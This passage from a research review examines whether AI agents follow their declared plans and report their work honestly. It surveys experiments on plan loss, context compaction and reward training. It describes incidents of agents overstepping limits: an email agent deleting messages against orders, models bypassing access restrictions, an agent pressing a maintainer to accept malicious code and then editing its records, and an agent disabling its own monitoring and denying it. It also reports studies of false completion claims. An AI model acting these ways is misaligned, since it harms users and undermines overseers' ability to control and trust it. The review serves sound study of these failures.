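Here $q$ is the agent's estimated belief about the current state $s$, $a$ is the action it took, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows, and $g$ is the estimated value of a state. Suppose the agent believes there is an 80% chance it is in cell A and a 20% chance it is in cell B. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going right is worth 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.32 for right, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.48.

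Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after. The agent's picture of its surroundings doesn't seem to have become any clearer. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

The gap may have fallen partly because of how the values were measured. The estimated values predicted 29.2% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. If the values estimated before reasoning are mostly noise, the agent's actions at that stage would look inconsistent with them however it acted.

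Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the agent to choose a direction. The agent's preference changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The preference had almost always settled before the agent stated its choice in words. Much of the reasoning therefore came after the decision, but the earlier part may have helped form it.

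To test whether written reasoning influences the action, researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different direction. They did this for 396 pairs and forced the agent to choose a direction each time. The agent gave the direction from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers had cut the text. It gave the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

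The researchers appended a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. This switched the forced choice in every case where the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Inserting a conclusion therefore had a large effect here, unlike editing facts in the file-moving experiment, which had almost none.

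However, the agent had to act straight after the inserted sentence, and might have rejected it if it had been free to keep reasoning. Models also seem less likely to question text that appears as their own. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from another source, such as the user or a tool. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims were attributed to another source.

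### Plans written many steps earlier

In these swap tests, the reasoning came immediately before the action. An agent may have declared its plan forty actions earlier, so the results may not apply to declared plans.

Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments offer a hint, because the researchers kept the agents' reasoning from earlier steps in some runs and deleted it in others. In eight-step runs, reasoning before each action cut Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking by 20.9 percentage points, but keeping the earlier reasoning as well changed the rate by only 0.5 points. Keeping it helped more in sixteen-step runs, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

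Old text can also mislead an agent that doesn't reason again before acting. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if it could see its old notes and in 10 if it couldn't. These notes described a changing situation and were not plans, but the results suggest that an old plan may have the most influence on an agent that doesn't reason again at each step.

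In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for a household task, then replayed the same thoughts, actions and observations with the plan deleted. The direction of the model's activations with and without the plan differed by 0.453 at the first action after the plan and by 0.110 at the second, where 0 means no difference. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead. Mehta and Datta measured activations, not actions, and the replayed thoughts could repeat parts of the deleted plan. They also had no control such as a shuffled plan, so the difference may not come from the plan's content.

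Adding a declared plan barely changes how often agents succeed. Oota and colleagues ran the same models with and without a declared plan on their four benchmarks. The plan raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. The plan could still have changed what the agents did without much effect on how often they succeeded.

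The closest experiment to editing an agent's plan is in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for debugging teams of agents in which an orchestrator writes the plan and instructs the others. DoVer goes back to a suspected mistake in a failed run, changes the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, and continues the run from there. On three sets of tasks, 29% to 67% of the trials were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the change. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen. An edited plan can therefore fail to change an agent's actions even when the agent is trying to follow it. A language model judged whether the agents had carried out each change, but Ma and colleagues used these judgments to check their diagnoses of the failures. Their results also combine changed plans with changed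 instructions.

We found no experiment that replaces an agent's own plan with another and then checks which plan its actions follow. Such an experiment would need two workable plans that call for different actions. The researchers would pause a run and let the agent continue from that point several times with each plan. They would also have to deal with the agent's earlier thoughts, which may repeat the old plan.

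Restarting a run from a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one, because the saved copies did not include the position of the random number generator. A fair test of a swapped plan would therefore restart the run from the same saved state with each plan and compare the two restarted runs.

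## Unannounced actions and inaccurate reports in real use

In most of the incidents that users and companies have made public, an agent broke an instruction or crossed a limit nobody had thought to write down. Few involve a declared plan, so they are only indirect evidence about whether agents follow their plans. But someone who approves a plan also assumes that the agent will do nothing serious outside it and that the final report will mention any departure. The incidents and the studies of agents' reports provide evidence about both assumptions.

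### Crossing a limit instead of stopping

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages, which broke her explicit instruction rather than a plan of its own, and continued after she told it to stop. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a much smaller test inbox. The instruction was probably lost when the software compressed the larger inbox to fit the model's context.

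Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction. Claude reached data that was behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In both cases it could have reported the obstacle and waited. The barriers implied that Claude should not bypass them, even if no one had said so.

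In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". This limit was also implied, since few users would think to forbid an agent from inventing a witness statement. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It still cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

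The most serious cases come from cybersecurity tests, where the agent's task is to break into a practice system. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the limit the models crossed was implied.

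The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in a similar test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, invented online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Some of the prompts contained mistakes, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, which leaves one among the other six models' 79.

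OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent given routine coding instructions had weakened the company's safety monitoring and later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A controlled test based on real incidents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test from incidents of this kind. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They described each case with three items, which they call an authorization contract:

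$$\mathcal{A}=(I,\mathcal{C},\mathcal{O})$$

Let $I$ be the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of actions that exceed what the user authorised. A run counts as exceeding authority if the agent takes any action in $\mathcal{O}$, whether or not it completes the task or causes harm.

In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user never mentioned posting, so the limit on posting is implied. The contracts contain no declared plans, and the study didn't test whether agents announced their actions beforehand.

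Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The agents worked in a simulated environment that left both the authorised and unauthorised routes open. They could also ask a simulated user questions, and this user refused any proposal that went too far. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, produced 6,864 runs.

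Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). In paired tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6% in the others. Asking may have prevented some breaches, since the simulated user would have refused them. But the agents chose when to ask, so the comparison doesn't show how much asking helped.

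Zhang and colleagues built every task around a limit that agents were known or expected to cross. Ordinary tasks often have no such limit, so the result doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised. All 286 tasks also come from the same 44 cases, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of runs. On the other hand, the test would have missed any breach that wasn't listed in a task's contract. The tasks were also short, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

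### Final reports that contradict the trace

If an agent departs from its plan while the user isn't watching, its final report may be the user's only way to find out. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%), and three or more in 57.

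They also built a program to detect such claims and tested it on 2,356 claims from these reports. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of the claims, or a fifth, were false or unsupported. More than a third of the reports contained at least one such claim.

Some false claims overstate an agent's success rather than misstate its actions. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, and only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or when.

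In one case of overstated success, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. An agent could overstate its success in this way even if it had carried out every step of its plan. Yang and colleagues compared reports with what the agents had done and achieved, not with any declared plan.

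Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent reported inaccurately in 22.6% of these episodes and broke an explicit constraint in 38.3%. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate-reporting episodes it did both, claiming to have met a condition that it had not met. This study and Yang and colleagues' study both drew on a collection of sessions called SWE-chat, so they are not fully independent.

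Controlled tests can measure more precisely whether an agent did the work it reported. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models an explicit instruction to review a set of files and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool's output. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. This is how they described those 774 incomplete reviews:

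| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review had gaps.

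These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. Earlier models had the same problem. As part of the evidence that agents claim actions they never took, Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3.

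### Error, lost context and knowing misstatement

An agent can write a false report for at least three reasons. It may have misread the evidence or never had it, it may have lost the evidence from its context, or it may have recognised the truth and written something else. The resulting reports can look identical. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what was in the agent's context when it wrote the report and how changing that context affects the report.

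| Explanation | The model's context when it wrote the report | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Lacked the evidence, or contained it in a form the model misread | Clearer evidence corrects the report |
| Lost context | No longer contained the instruction or result | Restoring it corrects the report |
| Knowing misstatement | Contained the evidence, and the model had recognised what it meant | Clearer evidence does not correct the report, or the report changes with whether the reader can check it |

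An agent's later confession is weak evidence of what was in its context when it acted. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if the instruction was missing from its context when it deleted the messages. The text the model received just before the first deletion would be much better evidence.

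Conversation logs often don't show why an agent's report was inaccurate. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, but about 48% of the causes they assigned to inaccurate reports were "cannot determine".

Smyth and colleagues chose files that fit within each model's context window, which ruled out one form of lost context. They make no claim about intent. Miscounting seems unlikely to explain all the false claims, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. But some agents had handed part of the work to other agents, and may have repeated what those agents told them. Researchers could investigate by stopping a run just before the final report and asking the agent which files no agent had opened. A correct list would show that the agent had access to this information,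 but not that it used it when writing the report.

The inaccurate reports also tend to overstate what the agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure. Random slips would probably have produced some reports that understated the work. A bias towards claiming success could explain the pattern, but an agent could have that bias without knowing that a particular claim is false.

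Written reasoning can provide stronger evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents could unknowingly run planted code because it had the same name as a standard software component. In 74% of the trials where the code ran, the agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point, but often left the risk out of its final report. Of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem, three denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The omissions seem more likely to have been knowing than the denials, because an agent that suspected a risk may not have realised that its own commands had triggered the code.

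Anthropic's September assessment went furthest in testing what a model knew. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this as a sincere mistake. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies given individual tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to identify a real system as real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its activations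 gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between what it wrote and what it represented internally.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. That falls between an honest error and a knowing misstatement. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour looked more like an error. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

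In the UK test, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This is harder to explain as an error, because it suggests that the model expected someone to object to the original. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

### Why incident reports give no base rate

A base rate is the share of all tasks in which something goes wrong. Published incidents give at best a count of the failures that someone noticed and chose to disclose. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, a share $p$ involves a breach, and a share $s$ of those breaches becomes public, the expected number of published incidents is

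$$N\times p\times s$$

If we know of ten incidents and one breach in a hundred becomes public, there were about 1,000 breaches. That is one breach per thousand tasks if agents carried out a million tasks, and one per million if they carried out a billion. In practice, the share of breaches that becomes public, $s$, is also unknown, and it is probably lowest for silent departures that do no visible damage.

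Even when a company has all the records, the incident rate it calculates depends on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found its first three incidents. These involved six runs, or one in 23,500. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in total, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of breach.

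*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of getting around restrictions below 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). The share of runs affected can be higher. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, about 2% of runs with 200 completions would contain a case. The rate also includes only cases that Anthropic's monitoring detected.

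Tang and colleagues' percentages are shares of the episodes that a developer objected to, so they are not base rates either. The share involving inaccurate reports grew over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so the growing share alone doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more common.

To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to sample ordinary runs at random, including runs that drew no complaint, and check the full trace of each. Yang and colleagues came closest for false reports. But their sample includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and they caution that the 37.2% figure applies only to the reports they sampled.

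## Why agents lose hold of a plan during long tasks

Agents complete long plans less often than short ones, but a constant chance of error at each step would account for much of that decline, so it can't show why any particular step fails. Experiments that change one thing at a time provide better evidence. In these, agents do worse when a summary deletes an instruction, when earlier mistakes stay in the history, when the step limit is too low, and when an executor misreads the situation. There is weaker evidence for the common explanations that agents lose track of a plan because it is far back in the context or because recent observations crowd it out. Most of these experiments measured whether agents obeyed a rule or solved a task, so they are only indirect evidence about plans.

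### Carrying out a supplied plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, which served as the plan for that turn, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

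Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, this gives 69 steps. A limit of 15 steps implies a $p$ of about 0.955. But $p$, the accuracy on individual turns, fell as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing both.

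Models that reason before answering can go much further. In a separate test, models received all the words at once and had to get the sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without reasoning, could not handle more than six. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the current limits are probably higher.

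The turn-by-turn test leaves out much of what makes a real plan hard to follow. Each new word arrived in the latest message, so the model never had to remember the plan or its place in it, and nothing unexpected happened. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that on real websites, agents with plans written by people had a plan completion rate of only 38.5% and finished 36.4% of the tasks. They often got stuck repeating actions that changed nothing on the page.

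### Errors that stay in the history

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models did worse when the history contained more errors. The histories had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the difference. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of its context, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history with no errors, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

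Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because the software had removed their earlier reasoning.

Reasoning gave less protection in a more realistic test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models ran a simulated investment fund whose stated goal was profit, while messages pressed them to choose companies with low emissions. The newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift from the goal as it had. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it.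 Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

These models inherited both a badly invested portfolio and a bad history, and either could have caused the trouble. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused agents just after a successful change to a database, then varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from that point. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

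| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |

The models did better when the history was true. In another test by Pakhomov and colleagues, an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of upcoming entries that the next model got right fell from 50% to 44%. Adding an accurate note about the mistake raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. So a visible mistake can also help an agent by showing what still needs fixing. In Sinha and colleagues' sums, by contrast, a wrong total existed only in the conversation.

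Agents also recover from many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors in the same run and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later ones on their own. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not. An error therefore doesn't always lead to more errors. However, these figures may overstate how often agents recover in general if the pairs come mostly from runs in which the agent had already recovered once.

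### A plan far back in the context

An agent's context can become very long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model used an average of 8 million tokens (word fragments) and 154 turns per problem. If that total counts the whole context again at every turn, the average context was about 52,000 tokens, and a 200-token plan would make up less than half a percent of it.

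Task length has some effect of its own. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when every earlier answer in the history was correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) added blocks of text to a task in which the model updates a written counter at every step. The added text harmed the counter far more than the rest of the work in each step. An agent might similarly lose its place in its plan even while it handles each action well.

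But distance alone doesn't always weaken an instruction. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to a goal set at the start, despite 30 steps of pressure to abandon it. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that departures from a user's instructions level off in long conversations, and that reminders reduce them. Reminders of the plan also helped SWE-agent fix more bugs, though most of the models running it followed the plan no more closely than before. A direct test of distance would vary only the amount of irrelevant text between the plan and the actions.

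### What summaries leave out

When the context gets too long, the software usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out part of the plan, the agent can carry out that part only by chance or by finding it somewhere else.

Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Governance Decay* using company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rules when it could see the full conversation, but it broke them 60% of the time when it saw only a summary that omitted them. When the rules were added back to the same summary, it never broke them. This shows that deleting the rules caused the violations, but the full conversation was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about very long contexts.

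The position of an instruction also matters. Summarising the conversation did not increase violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. An instructed plan in the system prompt may therefore survive, but a declared plan usually sits in the conversation, where the software can remove it when summarising, even after the user has approved it.

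Stronger models also lose instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. Across models, the first summary left out 0.92 rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Part of the rise could also come from the mix of models, if those that summarised most often also left out the most rules.

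In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build but 36% of the instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the requirements from the files it has already written. In the invented database migration, the agent could see from the half-finished code what it was building, but no file on disk would contain the instruction to test the backup first. Task scores may not reveal the loss, since the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the software summarised earlier and more often.

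Agents can also repeat work when they lose the record of having finished it. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They redid finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Deleting old text can also be harmless. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed selected blocks of earlier reasoning but kept all actions and results. The average reward on 260 tasks rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718.

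### The email agent

In the best-known case of an instruction apparently lost in a summary, Summer Yue's email agent deleted messages after she had told it to wait. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her explanation that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". He also describes screenshots in which Yue told the agent to stop three times in three minutes and it kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

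Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Those messages may not have reached the model while its commands were running. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

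*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 messages and an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before the software summarised its context. Afterwards, it deleted messages without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait for approval.

The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted messages in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries. In a cleaner comparison, sessions started from the same summaries and inboxes, but the next message repeated the instruction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes disobeyed an instruction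 it had just received. In one session, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### Reacting to the latest observation

An agent chooses one action at a time, and it may respond to the newest result with a sensible action that doesn't advance the plan. In a household task described in *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025), an agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet for the soap.

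Kim and colleagues changed the prompt so that, before each action, the agent described its situation in relation to the goal instead of thinking about what to do next. GPT-4o's success rate on the household tasks rose from 85.1% to 93.3%. Asking it to plan at the start instead raised the rate only to 85.8%. This suggests that agents benefit from returning to the goal as they work. But the new prompt also made the agent restate where it was and what it had found, which could have prevented the soap mistake even if the agent paid no more attention to the goal. The experiment used models from 2024, so the gain may be smaller with today's models.

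### Running out of steps

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of actions, which can leave the end of a plan undone even if the agent remembers it well. The last steps are often checks, such as running the test suite at the end of the migration plan.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between computer-using agents, measures the effect of step limits by running the same scenarios with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps. People needed about 10 steps on average. Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in only 0.5% of rounds, and doubling the limit raised its pass rate by just 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 89.2% of rounds. With 40 steps, its pass rate rose from 3% to 13%, but it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, and still ran out in 44.1% of rounds. A low limit therefore causes some failures, but an agent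 that keeps repeating work will use up a higher limit too.

Other problems also use up steps. In the grid test by Pakhomov and colleagues, models used all 24 steps in 80% of runs after the falsified history and in 60% after the accurate note. The 24-step limit may therefore explain part of the difference in how many entries the models got right.

An agent that knew it was running out of budget could do the most important remaining steps first. But *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation (about 0.35, across five agents) between an agent's capability and how well it estimated its remaining budget.

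### When planner and executor disagree

Handing the plan to a separate executor keeps the steps in order, but the planner and executor may interpret the same situation differently. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in grid puzzles. At each handover, the planner and the executor separately described the same screen in a fixed form. In one case, the executor recorded a box one column too far to the right, then pushed it too far and made the puzzle unsolvable.

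The two models disagreed about the facts at least once in 85% of failed runs, while the executor failed to pursue its assigned subgoal in 31%. The 85% is less striking given that, even when Claude Opus 5 played both roles, the descriptions differed at 26.5% of handovers. At that rate, if handovers were independent, a run with six of them would have an 84% chance of at least one disagreement, whether it succeeded or failed.

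The interventions are more convincing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as executor, impossible subgoals. It returned them to the planner in its first response only 0.4% of the time. Adding the relevant facts about the puzzle raised that rate to 94.5%, while adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Giving both the planner and the executor a correct description also raised one pair of models' success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%. That gain may come as much from better information as from agreement, since two models can agree on a wrong description.

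Much of the disagreement came from reading images. When GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, replacing screenshots with text reduced disagreement from 41.6% to 2.5% of handovers. An executor could also misunderstand the planner's wording, such as by taking "back up the database" to mean only the main tables. Li and colleagues compared the two models' descriptions of the puzzle, not their interpretations of the instruction, so the results don't show how often such misunderstandings happen.

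## How rewarding only results can separate plans from actions

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its final result, not for the plan or reasoning behind it. It suits tasks whose results a program can check, for example by running a test suite or comparing an answer with the correct one. Nobody has to judge whether the agent followed its plan, which saves effort. But the agent loses reward for departing from its plan only if the departure makes the result worse, so this kind of training is a plausible cause when an agent's actions don't match its plan. The same reward can also make an agent follow its plan more closely if it needs the written plan to choose well.

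### Four attempts at one task

During training, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. A common method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt only with the others at the same task. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, used it to train an agent that answers questions about long videos. They compute an advantage for each attempt:

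$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)+\delta}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent can try approach X or approach Y, and gets 1 for success and 0 for failure.

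| Attempt | Plan | Action | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Succeeds | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | X | Y | Succeeds | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | X | X | Fails | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Y | Y | Fails | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Attempt 2 gets the same reinforcement as attempt 1, even though the agent didn't follow its plan in attempt 2.

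The effect on plan fidelity is easier to see if we split the probability of an attempt into two parts. With $q$ for the task, $p$ for the plan and $a$ for the action, and leaving out observations,

$$\log\pi(p,a\mid q)=\log\pi(p\mid q)+\log\pi(a\mid p,q)$$

The update uses the same advantage to raise or lower both terms. After plan X, doing X receives +1 from attempt 1 and −1 from attempt 3, which cancel, while doing Y receives +1 from attempt 2. After plan Y, doing Y receives −1 from attempt 4. So this update makes a mismatch more likely after either plan. The agent kept to its plan in three of the four attempts, but it happened to fail in two of those three.

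The results of four attempts are mostly luck, but training uses many thousands. Suppose that in the long run X succeeds 80% of the time and Y 40%, whatever the plan says. Rewarding success then makes the agent more likely to do X after either plan, which raises fidelity after plan X and lowers it after plan Y. The agent also learns to write plan X more often, as long as it usually does what it plans. For example, if it follows 70% of its plans, it succeeds 68% of the time after plan X and 52% after plan Y.

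Training could therefore end with an agent that always plans X and does X, or with one that does X whatever it has planned. Both succeed 80% of the time, so they earn the same average reward. Once the agent does X regardless of its plan, it succeeds equally often after writing plan X or plan Y, so the reward doesn't discourage it from writing plan Y.

### Credit for every step

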